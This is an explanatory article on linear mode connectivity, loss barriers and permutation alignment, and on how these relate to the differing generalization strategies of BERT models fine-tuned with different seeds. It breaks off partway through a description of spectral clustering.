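# Linear mode connectivity and the generalization strategies of fine-tuned models

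## Fine-tuning, hidden differences between equal models, and the straight line between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train it, a developer runs it on examples with known answers, computes a loss (a number that is high when the outputs are wrong and low when they are right), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, repeats this step many times on small random batches of examples.

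Language models are usually trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large body of general text and a task that needs no human labels, such as filling in hidden words. The second, fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller set of labelled examples for one particular job. Much of the research on this subject uses BERT, a family of language models that Google released in 2018.

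Two fine-tuning runs that start from the same BERT weights and use the same data still end with different weights if their random seeds differ. The seed is the number that initializes the computer's random number generator. It determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small output layer added to BERT for the new task.

Every possible setting of a model's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss gives each point a height, forming the loss surface, and training moves the weights downhill on it. The surface depends on the examples used to compute the loss, so two models can have the same loss on ordinary test data but very different losses on another kind of data.

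### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much the random seed matters. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the smaller BERT model on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model outputs one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral otherwise. For example, "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me" are a contradiction. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same data. They differed only in the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the examples.

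All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI examples they had not trained on. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526. These results alone would give a developer no reason to prefer one copy to another.

These test examples are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data. The copies then faced an out-of-distribution test called HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had built to catch models that reach good MNLI scores by shortcut. HANS targets three shortcuts, which its makers call heuristics. Each of them outputs "entailment" under a condition that is easy to check and often misleading:

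- The lexical overlap heuristic applies whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in whatever order. It goes wrong on "The doctor was paid by the actor", from which it infers "The doctor paid the actor".
- The subsequence heuristic applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It leads from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic applies when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical part of the premise. It leads from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

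The heuristics are nested, because a grammatical part of a sentence is normally also an unbroken stretch of it, and a stretch shares all its words with the whole. Each group of test cases in HANS therefore excludes pairs that a narrower heuristic would also cover. HANS has ten sentence templates per heuristic, with 1,000 pairs generated from each. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%, while a model that strictly follows a heuristic scores near 100% on the half where the heuristic works and near 0% on the other. A test set designed to make a particular shortcut fail is called a diagnostic set.

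A model might pick up these shortcuts because the MNLI training data contain far more cases that support them than contradict them. The lexical overlap heuristic has 2,158 supporting cases and 261 contradicting ones, the subsequence heuristic has 1,274 and 72, and the constituent heuristic has 1,004 and 58. Even the 261 cases that contradict lexical overlap are weak evidence against it, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can get those right with a crude rule about the word "not". Treating word overlap as proof of entailment therefore hardly raises a model's loss on MNLI.

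Here is how the 100 copies did on the HANS examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer, with their MNLI scores for comparison:

| Test examples | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, not used in training | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| of these: passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |
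| HANS, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% |

Most of the variation is in the lexical overlap group. Some copies always judged that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, while others got two thirds of such pairs right. In the constituent group, only one type of example varied this much. On premises such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which doesn't imply that the senators ran, scores ranged from 14% to 70%.

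The top scores in these ranges are less impressive than they look. A copy that scores 55% on the lexical overlap group does about as well as random guessing, and no copy could handle passives. So the copies apply the same shortcut to very different degrees, rather than some having learned English syntax and others not. Researchers call the rule that a model in effect follows on unfamiliar inputs its generalization strategy. The words "in effect" are needed because a HANS score measures only the model's outputs, not the computation that produced them.

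### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, a group mostly at Google, named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but differ in ways that matter elsewhere. The pipeline checks only the held-out score, so which of these models it returns is arbitrary. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of training data that reward a shortcut so strongly that the best possible score requires it, in which case every run should show the same defect. Under underspecification, a model without the defect can score just as well, but the pipeline has no way to select it. The 100 BERT copies seem to show both problems, since they all fail on passives but vary widely on swapped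 subjects and objects.

A small example from the same paper shows the mechanism without a neural network. In the standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, with invented figures, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early weeks equally well, but the first implies that each case initially infects about 3 others and the second implies 1.4. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the starting guess for D determined which solution it reached. Two solutions with identical fit predicted epidemic peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

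They also repeated the HANS experiment with the larger BERT, which has 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times on MNLI. The 100 models scored 83.4% to 84.4% on MNLI, and the rank correlation between that score and the HANS score was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Choosing the model with the highest MNLI score is therefore close to choosing at random for HANS performance.

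Small gaps between seeds may not even mean much on the ordinary test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The 15% of seeds with the highest validation scores beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 percentage points. The larger BERT was less stable on MRPC, and its validation scores were more informative about test performance. So small gaps are more likely to be noise when all runs succeed than when some fail outright.

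One remedy is to run diagnostic sets, such as HANS, on every candidate model. That works if somebody has already thought of the shortcut and written a few thousand examples that expose it. For shortcuts that nobody has thought of, it would help to find some sign in the models themselves. McCoy and colleagues suggested that their 100 copies vary because the loss surface has many local minima that are equally easy for the training procedure to reach, so the seed decides which one a run falls into. They did not examine the loss surface to check, but there is a simple way to do so that needs no diagnostic set or further training.

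### The straight line and the barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the full lists of weights of two fine-tuned models with the same architecture. Linear interpolation makes a new model by averaging the two lists entry by entry:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The new model is model A at α = 1 and model B at α = 0. At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its values in the two. As α goes from 0 to 1, the new model moves along a straight line through weight space. Each point on the line is a complete network that can be tested. A network's output is far from a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good models may be bad.

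The barrier height measures how bad the line gets. In the form that Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, use, with L for the loss, it is

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[\,L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of the mixed model. The term in round brackets is the same mix of the two original losses, in other words the height one would expect if the surface between the two models were a plain slope. With invented losses at five points, the calculation goes as follows:

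| α | Loss of the mixed model | Mix of the two losses | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model B) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 1 (model A) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.15, the largest entry in the last column. It can never be negative, because the rise is always zero at the two ends. If the mixed models' losses were all below the straight line between the losses of A and B, the barrier would be 0.

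An older formula, from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), subtracts the average of the two end values from the highest value on the line. For the table above, that gives 0.61 − 0.44 = 0.17. *BUMP* (2026) still uses this formula but adds the condition that the two models have about the same loss. Without that condition, the formula would give a barrier of 0.04 for a loss that climbed evenly from 0.40 to 0.48 with no hump. For equally good models, the older and newer formulas give nearly the same result.

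Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is zero up to noise ("mode" is another word for a minimum that training finds). Researchers choose how much counts as noise. Frankle and colleagues used the error rate instead of the loss, tested 30 evenly spaced points, and treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no rise. A coarse grid can only understate the barrier, since the peak may fall between two points. Researchers normally compute barriers on training data or in-distribution test data, so a barrier measures how mixed models perform on familiar inputs, while a HANS score measures how unmixed models perform on unfamiliar ones. The definitions don't imply any link between the two, so only experiments can establish one.

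### Basins, and why the line has to be straight

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) complain that the literature uses "basin" loosely for any area of low loss, and they give a stricter definition. Their basin is a convex region, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The loss must be nearly the same almost everywhere inside the region and must rise just outside its edge. Without the requirement about the edge, any small patch where the loss is flat would qualify.

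Juneja and colleagues drop the edge and keep the straight lines. For them a convex region is a basin, up to a tolerance ε, if every weighted average of models in it satisfies

$$L\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k w_k\Big) \le \varepsilon + \sum_k \alpha_k L(w_k)$$

where the w_k are models in the region and the α_k are non-negative shares that add up to 1. With two models this says that the barrier is at most ε. With three or more it asks for something stronger, because there can be a hump in the middle of a triangle whose sides are all flat.

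Two models that are each linearly connected to a third may not be linearly connected to each other. In a valley with a right-angled bend, with model B at the corner and models A and C on either side of it, the lines from A to B and from B to C stay on the valley floor, but the line from A to C goes over the hill. Pairwise barriers alone therefore don't sort models into basins. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Butterfly Effect* that a barrier between two models shows that no single convex basin holds both. Concluding that two models share a convex basin because there is no barrier between them requires extra assumptions.

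The focus on straight lines goes back to two discoveries made in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and measured the error along the straight line between them. For one architecture, the test error on a ten-class image task reached 90% at the midpoint, the same as guessing. For two others, the worst values were 80% and 66%. They then replaced the straight line with a path that had a single bend, and trained the position of the bend while keeping the end models fixed. At each step they drew a random point on the path, computed its loss, and moved the bend in the direction that lowered it. The finished path had nearly constant training loss and test error along its whole length.

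Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found the same thing independently with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, moved each intermediate network downhill in loss at right angles to the chain, and added new networks wherever a hump in the loss remained. Loss was essentially flat along the resulting paths, with a slight rise in test error. They concluded that the minima of a modern network are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the result from paths to volumes of low loss that join many independently trained networks.

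If curved paths counted, nearly all good models would be in the same basin, so the term would not help tell them apart. Kwok and colleagues give this as one reason for using straight lines. Another, more practical reason they give is that averaging two models' weights produces a point on the straight line between them.

Garipov and colleagues also combined the predictions of a network at one end of a path with those of a second network further along it. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as the two end networks combined, so the two must have been making different mistakes even though the loss had stayed flat between them. Models joined by a low-loss path can therefore behave quite differently, at least when the path is curved and the models are image classifiers trained from scratch.

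Fine-tuned models are a special case because they can all start from the same pretrained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers this way and found no barrier between them, and many researchers have since assumed this is normal. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents it as a theorem about any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, whatever the task, though the original result was an experiment on image classifiers. If the assumption holds, the 100 BERT copies should all lie in one basin, and their differences on HANS would have to arise within it.

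Juneja and colleagues tested the copies and found barriers between some of them. They grouped the models by convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models, and the resulting clusters correlated with HANS scores. This suggests a second view, in which different basins hold different generalization strategies.

A third view is that a barrier has too many other causes to be good evidence about strategy. Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weights but not its outputs, so there can be a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Network width also matters. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening independently trained networks was enough to make their averages perform as well as the originals, without reordering any neurons. On the first view, there should be no barrier between two fine-tuned models. On the second,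 a barrier may be strong evidence about how they generalize, and on the third, it may be almost no evidence at all.

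## The view that fine-tuned models share one basin

The case for a single basin begins with image classifiers trained from scratch. Two training runs usually end with a barrier between them, even if they differ only in their randomness. Frankle and colleagues studied how much training the runs must share to avoid this barrier.

### Splitting one training run in two

Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images. Each copy received the images in its own random order and with its own random alterations. They measured the barrier between the finished copies and averaged it over nine repetitions.

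With k = 0, the copies share nothing but their random starting weights. Only LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, came through this well, with a rise of less than one percentage point. For every larger network, the error on the line climbed to the level of random guessing. As k grew the barrier shrank, and it was gone fairly early in training:

| Network | Images | Split after which there is no barrier | Share of training |
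|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photo collection) | pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | pass 18 through the data | 20% |

These figures are for test images. The results for the two largest networks differ on training images, where ResNet-50 needed a later split and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at every split point tested.

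A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could explain the smaller barriers. If the split came after the last step of training, the barrier would be zero by construction. To check this, they gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, restarting the step-size schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so they depend on the state of the network at the split and not on the amount of training that remains.

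The same experiments gave some reason to think that linear connectivity reflects more than the shape of the loss surface. Some networks can still train to full accuracy after pruning removes most of their weights. Among the most heavily pruned networks, only those whose copies also ended up linearly connected reached full accuracy. *Model Merging* (2026) still gives the main result as the standard account of how vision models settle into one linearly connected region early in training.

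### Fine-tuning from shared weights

Fine-tuned copies of a model share all of pretraining before they split, which gives some reason to expect them to stay in one basin. Frankle and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because their copies continued with the same task after the split, whereas fine-tuning changes the data and therefore the loss surface. Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether copies stay together under fine-tuning.

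Neyshabur and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, gave it a new output layer with random weights, and fine-tuned it on other images. One target was CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with five conditions to diagnose. The other three came from DomainNet, which has photographs, clip art and quick hand-drawn sketches of the same 345 kinds of object. They fine-tuned on 50,000 images for each target and, for comparison, trained the same architecture on the same images from random weights. Pretraining helped a lot. On clip art, the fine-tuned model reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the model trained from scratch.

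There was generally no barrier between two fine-tuned models, and some of the mixed models did slightly better than both originals. Models trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, which were only slightly smaller when both models started from the same random weights. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' result for k = 0. Neyshabur and colleagues also tested whether the DomainNet models met their stricter definition of a basin. Within the region around each pair of fine-tuned models, the test error typically differed from its average by about half a percentage point or less.

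They then mixed models fine-tuned on different kinds of image, for example one on clip art and one on photographs. This should be a harder test, because the two models had minimized different losses. They found a boost in accuracy in the middle of the line instead of a barrier, and concluded that all their fine-tuned DomainNet models were in one basin.

One explanation is that fine-tuning barely moves the weights. The measured distance between two fine-tuned clip-art models was 178, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch. The X-ray models fit this explanation less well. The distance was 200 between fine-tuned models and 255 between models trained from scratch, yet the models trained from scratch still had a barrier between them. Being close together probably helps, but it can't fully explain why fine-tuned models share a basin.

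Neyshabur and colleagues also reported that fine-tuned models make similar mistakes, which bears more directly on whether new seeds give different models, but their counts for clip art are less clear. Two fine-tuned models were both wrong on 3,165 test images, and only one of them was wrong on another 1,203. For two models trained from scratch, the counts were 5,359 and 1,631. The fine-tuned pair disagreed on fewer images, but mostly because it made fewer mistakes overall. Of the images that at least one model in the pair got wrong, only one model was wrong on 28% for the fine-tuned pair and 23% for the other pair. On the X-rays, however, the fine-tuned pair shared a larger proportion of its mistakes for most of the five conditions. So the loss can stay flat along the line between two models that still disagree on quite a few individual images, even of familiar kinds.

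Neyshabur and colleagues' result still stands for image classifiers, but later descriptions often overstate it. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) cites it as showing that fine-tuning from one pretrained starting point "always leads to the same basin", although the experiment tested only one architecture with one kind of pretraining.

### Reordering the neurons

A more ambitious version of the view covers networks that share no training. It starts from the fact that the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and each neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In network A, neuron 1 receives the first input and neuron 2 the second, and the output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. Network B is the same except that its two neurons have swapped places, so A and B compute the same function.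 But if we average their weights, each neuron receives half of each input, and both output weights become 0, the average of 1 and −1. The averaged network therefore outputs 0 for every input. If we swap B's neurons back before averaging, the average is A.

In general, if W_ℓ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ and b_ℓ its list of constant terms, a permutation matrix P reorders the neurons of that layer by the replacement

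$$W_\ell \to P\,W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell \to P\,b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1} \to W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

The last change makes the next layer read the neurons in their new order, so the network's output stays the same.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that these swaps account for nearly all barriers. They proposed that if networks are wide enough (have enough neurons per layer), most of those found by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that no barrier remains between them. They called the conjecture bold and proved it only for untrained networks with one hidden layer and random weights.

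They could not search all the possible orderings of a trained network's neurons, since a ResNet-50 has about 10^55109 of them. Instead, they compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between random reorderings of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar in size, as one would expect if independent training runs found the same solution with its neurons shuffled. But this is weak evidence for deep networks, where both kinds of barrier are about as high as they can get and so would match whatever their causes.

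Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, went further and looked for the right orderings. Doing this is called permutation alignment, and they had three ways of doing it:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same images and pairs up the neurons whose outputs are most alike.
- Weight matching ignores the data and looks for the ordering of B's neurons that brings its weights closest to A's. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm solves one layer while holding the others fixed and repeats until nothing changes. It takes seconds to minutes.
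- The slowest method trains the ordering itself, using the loss of the model halfway between A and B. It gave the best results, though not by much.

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between two independently trained ResNets, which Ainsworth and colleagues believed nobody had done before. On ImageNet, the barrier shrank by 67%.

If this holds in general, it makes a strong case that fine-tuned models share one basin. Models fine-tuned from the same weights start with their neurons in the same order, so they should need little or no realignment. It would be odd for them to have barriers between them when unrelated networks have none after alignment.

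### Conditions on width and normalization

On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues still found a barrier after aligning networks of standard width, and it fell to zero only when they widened the networks. They guessed that a wider network would do better on ImageNet as well. Since width alone was enough in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, it is unclear how much the alignment contributed to the CIFAR-10 result.

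It also depended on normalization. A normalization layer rescales the outputs of neurons to a standard average and spread. The usual kind in ResNets, batch normalization, relies at test time on statistics stored during training. As Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) point out in *REPAIR*, the ResNets with no barrier used layer normalization instead, which rescales each input afresh. They also worked out why this might matter. Let X₁ and X₂ be the outputs of two matched neurons (before the nonlinearity), with about the same variance and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

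$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1)$$

If the neurons matched perfectly, ρ would be 1 and averaging would preserve all the variance. In practice, ρ is around 0.4 even after alignment, so the averaged neuron has only about 70% of the original variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the lost variance seems to build up with depth. By the last layers of an averaged VGG or ResNet-50, the variance had fallen more than tenfold. The neurons there give almost the same output for every input, so the network can barely distinguish between inputs.

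Jordan and colleagues corrected this by rescaling each neuron of the averaged model so that the mean and spread of its activations matched the average of the two originals. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier between aligned networks fell by 90%, to 1.5%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it fell from 76% to 20%, which is still large. The rescaled model is no longer on the straight line between the originals, so these results show that aligned networks can be merged well, which is a slightly weaker claim than linear mode connectivity.

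Other work found cases where alignment was not enough. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found a notable barrier between convolutional networks, the standard type for images, even after reordering. With large learning rates (large training steps), the solutions seemed to differ by more than their ordering. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argued that the existing evidence covered networks only in pairs. Any two networks may have an ordering that removes the barrier between them, but a shared basin would need one ordering per network that works for all pairs at once. The paper also found that barriers among three networks fall as width increases, which is some evidence that wide networks might meet this stronger condition.

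Ainsworth and colleagues admit that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for realistic networks, because a good ordering might exist even if an algorithm fails to find one. They constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, but ordinary training is unlikely to find them. They concluded that connectivity comes from the training method, not the architecture. They did not find connectivity early in training; it emerged gradually.

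As of 2026, the conjecture holds as a tendency with exceptions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, summarize the literature as finding that loss typically doesn't stay low along a straight line between models' raw weights, but often does once the symmetries are taken into account. In their experiments on pretraining the language model GPT-2, plain linear interpolation met a substantial loss barrier, but curved paths of low loss existed.

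### From averaging to path independence

The shared-basin view also has an argument from practice. Developers often fine-tune a model several times and average the results, and for image models the average often beats its ingredients. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), connects this to the question of how much the seed matters. The post calls a training process path independent if it reaches roughly the same outcome whatever the irrelevant details, such as the order of the data or the random starting weights of the new layers. The argument then runs as follows:

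1. Averaging fine-tuned models can only work if there is no high barrier between them, since the average lies on the line.
2. If a training process always produces linearly connected models, the models probably rely on similar mechanisms. The post cites experiments on image models and on BERT for this step.
3. So where averaging reliably works, fine-tuning is approximately path independent.

If this is right, a developer who reruns fine-tuning with ten new seeds mostly gets the same model ten times. If one of them relies on a shortcut, the others probably do too, so there's little to gain from choosing among them. The post applies this to filtering candidates with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A filter is useful only if some candidates pass and others fail, and with path-independent fine-tuning they would tend to pass or fail together.

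The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is also the weakest, because the two fine-tuned clip-art models got different images wrong even though the loss was flat along the line between them. The argument is also in some tension with the success of averaging. If the fine-tuned models were the same, averaging them would bring little benefit. The average often outperforms the individual models, which suggests that they differ in some way that matters, even if they share a basin.

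The post, which its author says took about two hours to write, suggests that fine-tuning is path independent only for models pretrained close to convergence, the point where further training brings little improvement. The largest language models typically go through their data about once, so the post predicts that the result of fine-tuning them will depend on the seed. As a practical sign of this, it mentions that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained 3 to 10 seeds of its reward models, which score summary quality, and got better performance by selecting among them.

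In 2022, nearly all the evidence for the shared-basin view came from image classification, and this was the view's main problem. Frankle, Neyshabur, Entezari, Ainsworth and their colleagues all ran their main experiments on digits, photographs, drawings and X-rays. Neyshabur and colleagues limited their claims to images and warned that text differed in the nature of the data, the methods of pretraining, and the size of the shift from the pretraining data to the new task. The review of earlier work in *Git Re-Basin* already listed an exception, the barriers that Juneja and colleagues had found between fine-tuned models.

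## The BERT study that found separate basins for separate heuristics

That exception comes from a study that Juneja and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. They started all their models from the same pretrained weights, as in the work on fine-tuned image classifiers, but fine-tuned them on text instead of images. They looked for barriers between models that differed only in their random seed, then checked whether those barriers separated models with different scores on diagnostic sets.

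### Three tasks and 248 models

Every model in the study is a copy of the smaller BERT, fine-tuned for one of three tasks. For natural language inference, Juneja and colleagues reused the 100 copies that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned on MNLI, whose HANS scores were already known to vary widely. Because MNLI has three labels and HANS has only two, they took the higher of a model's scores for "neutral" and "contradiction" as its score for "non-entailment".

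The next task uses Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has 400,000 pairs of questions, and the model has to decide whether the questions in each pair are duplicates. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, consists of QQP questions with their words rearranged, which can change the meaning. An invented example is "How do I change euros into dollars?" and "How do I change dollars into euros?", which use the same words but have different meanings. A model that relies on shared words would label them duplicates.

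The last task is judging whether sentences are grammatical. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) collects sentences from the linguistics literature and labels them acceptable ("Betsy buttered the toast") or unacceptable ("Betsy buttered at the toast"). One of its test sets comes from the same papers as the training data, and another comes from different papers. Unlike HANS and PAWS-QQP, the second set doesn't target a particular shortcut. The rules a model saw in training may not apply to it, so the model needs some general ability to recognize bad English to do well.

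| | MNLI | QQP | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Are two questions duplicates? | Is a sentence acceptable English? |
| Number of models | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Passes through the training data | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| What the seed changes | Data order, classifier's starting weights | Data order, classifier's starting weights | Data order |
| Out-of-distribution test | HANS | PAWS-QQP | Sentences from other papers |

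The CoLA models differ less from one another at the start because they come from a different training script. Google's script, which produced the MNLI and QQP models, gave weaker barriers on CoLA than Hugging Face's script, so Juneja and colleagues used Hugging Face's. This choice was reasonable because they wanted to know what barriers correlate with, but we can't use the CoLA results to estimate how common barriers are in ordinary fine-tuning.

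They call a model with a low diagnostic score a heuristic model and one with a high score a generalizing model. These labels are relative, since even the best MNLI copies do little better than guessing on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

### Barriers between the best and worst copies

Juneja and colleagues began with the five best and the five worst MNLI copies on the lexical overlap part of HANS. They interpolated between pairs of these copies in steps of 0.1, which gives eleven models per pair, including the two ends. For each pair, they drew 512 random examples from MNLI, the dataset the copies were fine-tuned on, and measured the loss of all eleven models on them.

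There was little or no loss barrier on the straight line between the weights of two of the worst copies, or between those of two of the best. The loss even fell in the middle of the line, and it fell further between two of the best. Between a good copy and a bad one, it rose to a peak partway along the line. All ten copies had started from the same weights and seen the same data, so the barriers between good and bad copies contradict the view that fine-tuning from one pretrained model always ends in one basin.

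They also looked at three models at a time. Three points define a plane, so they could map the loss across the triangle between the models. In a triangle that joined good and bad copies, a large area of high loss cut into the edge between them. Triangles of three good or three bad copies had a smaller area of high loss in the middle, and it was smallest for the good ones. So even copies with similar HANS scores do not sit in a perfectly bowl-shaped region, and whether they share a basin depends on how large a rise in loss one ignores.

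Differences in neuron order could have caused these barriers. To check, Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods of Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa to the neurons within each attention head, a component of BERT that combines information from different words of the input. The neurons were already in matching order, as expected for copies that start from the same weights, though the researchers note that the methods may have missed a better ordering.

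Juneja and colleagues also easily found bent paths of low loss between good copies and bad ones, as the earlier work on curved paths would predict. The MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along these paths, but the loss on the lexical overlap part of HANS peaked in between, and models further along the path did worse on it. The connected low-loss region therefore contains many models that rely heavily on word overlap, though ordinary training often ends at better ones. The earlier work on images had found such differences along a flat path only on familiar data, but here they appear on unfamiliar data too.

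### The convexity gap

Averaging models inside an ε-convex basin raises the loss by at most ε. If ε is zero, the loss surface over the basin is convex, meaning it curves upward like a bowl or is flat everywhere. Juneja and colleagues wanted a region in which straight lines connect all models to the same low points, so that training could in principle take any of them to the same place.

Suppose A and B are two models in such a region. The whole line between them is also in the region. So is any shorter stretch of that line, and the two ends of that stretch are themselves models in the region. The definition applies to them too, so there can be no barrier higher than ε on the stretch. This holds for every stretch of the line, so the largest barrier on any of them is at most ε. That largest barrier is the convexity gap:

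$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \gamma,\,\beta \le 1} \mathrm{BH}\big(\gamma\theta_A + (1-\gamma)\theta_B,\;\; \beta\theta_A + (1-\beta)\theta_B\big)$$

Here BH is the barrier height, and γ and β mark the two ends of the stretch. With γ = 1 and β = 0 the stretch is the whole line, so the gap can never be smaller than the ordinary barrier. It can be larger, as an example with invented losses shows. Take five equally spaced points on the line between two models:

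| Point | 1 (one model) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (other model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Straight mix of the two end losses | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The loss never goes above the straight mix, so the barrier is 0. But there is a hump at point 3, between two dips. To find the convexity gap, we compute the barrier for each stretch that has at least one point inside it:

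| Stretch | Loss at its ends | Barrier on the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.60 and 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.60 and 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.35 and 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.45 and 0.40 | 0 |

The convexity gap is 0.10, from the stretch between the two dips. A real comparison with eleven points has 45 such stretches, but checking them requires only the eleven losses, with no extra runs of the models.

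This difference matters for fine-tuned models because interpolating from one toward another often lowers the loss at first. The loss can dip near both ends of the line and still have a hump in the middle, which the ordinary barrier misses if the loss at the endpoints is high enough. The convexity gap detects the hump, which shows that the two dips lie in different basins.

On the MNLI copies, the convexity gap also worked better than barrier height. When Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by barrier height, the groups correlated with scores on the lexical overlap part of HANS at about 0.5. Grouping by the convexity gap gave a correlation of 0.67. The area under the loss curve, measured from its lowest point, also gave 0.67, but the groups were less clearly separated.

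### From pairwise gaps to clusters

A set of 100 models has 4,950 pairs, and each pair has its own gap. To sort the models into groups, Juneja and colleagues used spectral clustering, a method that starts from a table of connections and needs no other information about the items. It works like this:

1. Compute the convexity gap for every pair of models.
2. Convert each gap into a similarity, so that two models with a small gap have a strong link and two with a large gap have a weak one. They do not state which formula they used for this.
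3. Give each model a number such that strongly linked models get similar numbers. If s_ij is the strength of the link between models i and j, and x_i is the number for model i, the method looks for the numbers that minimize the sum below.
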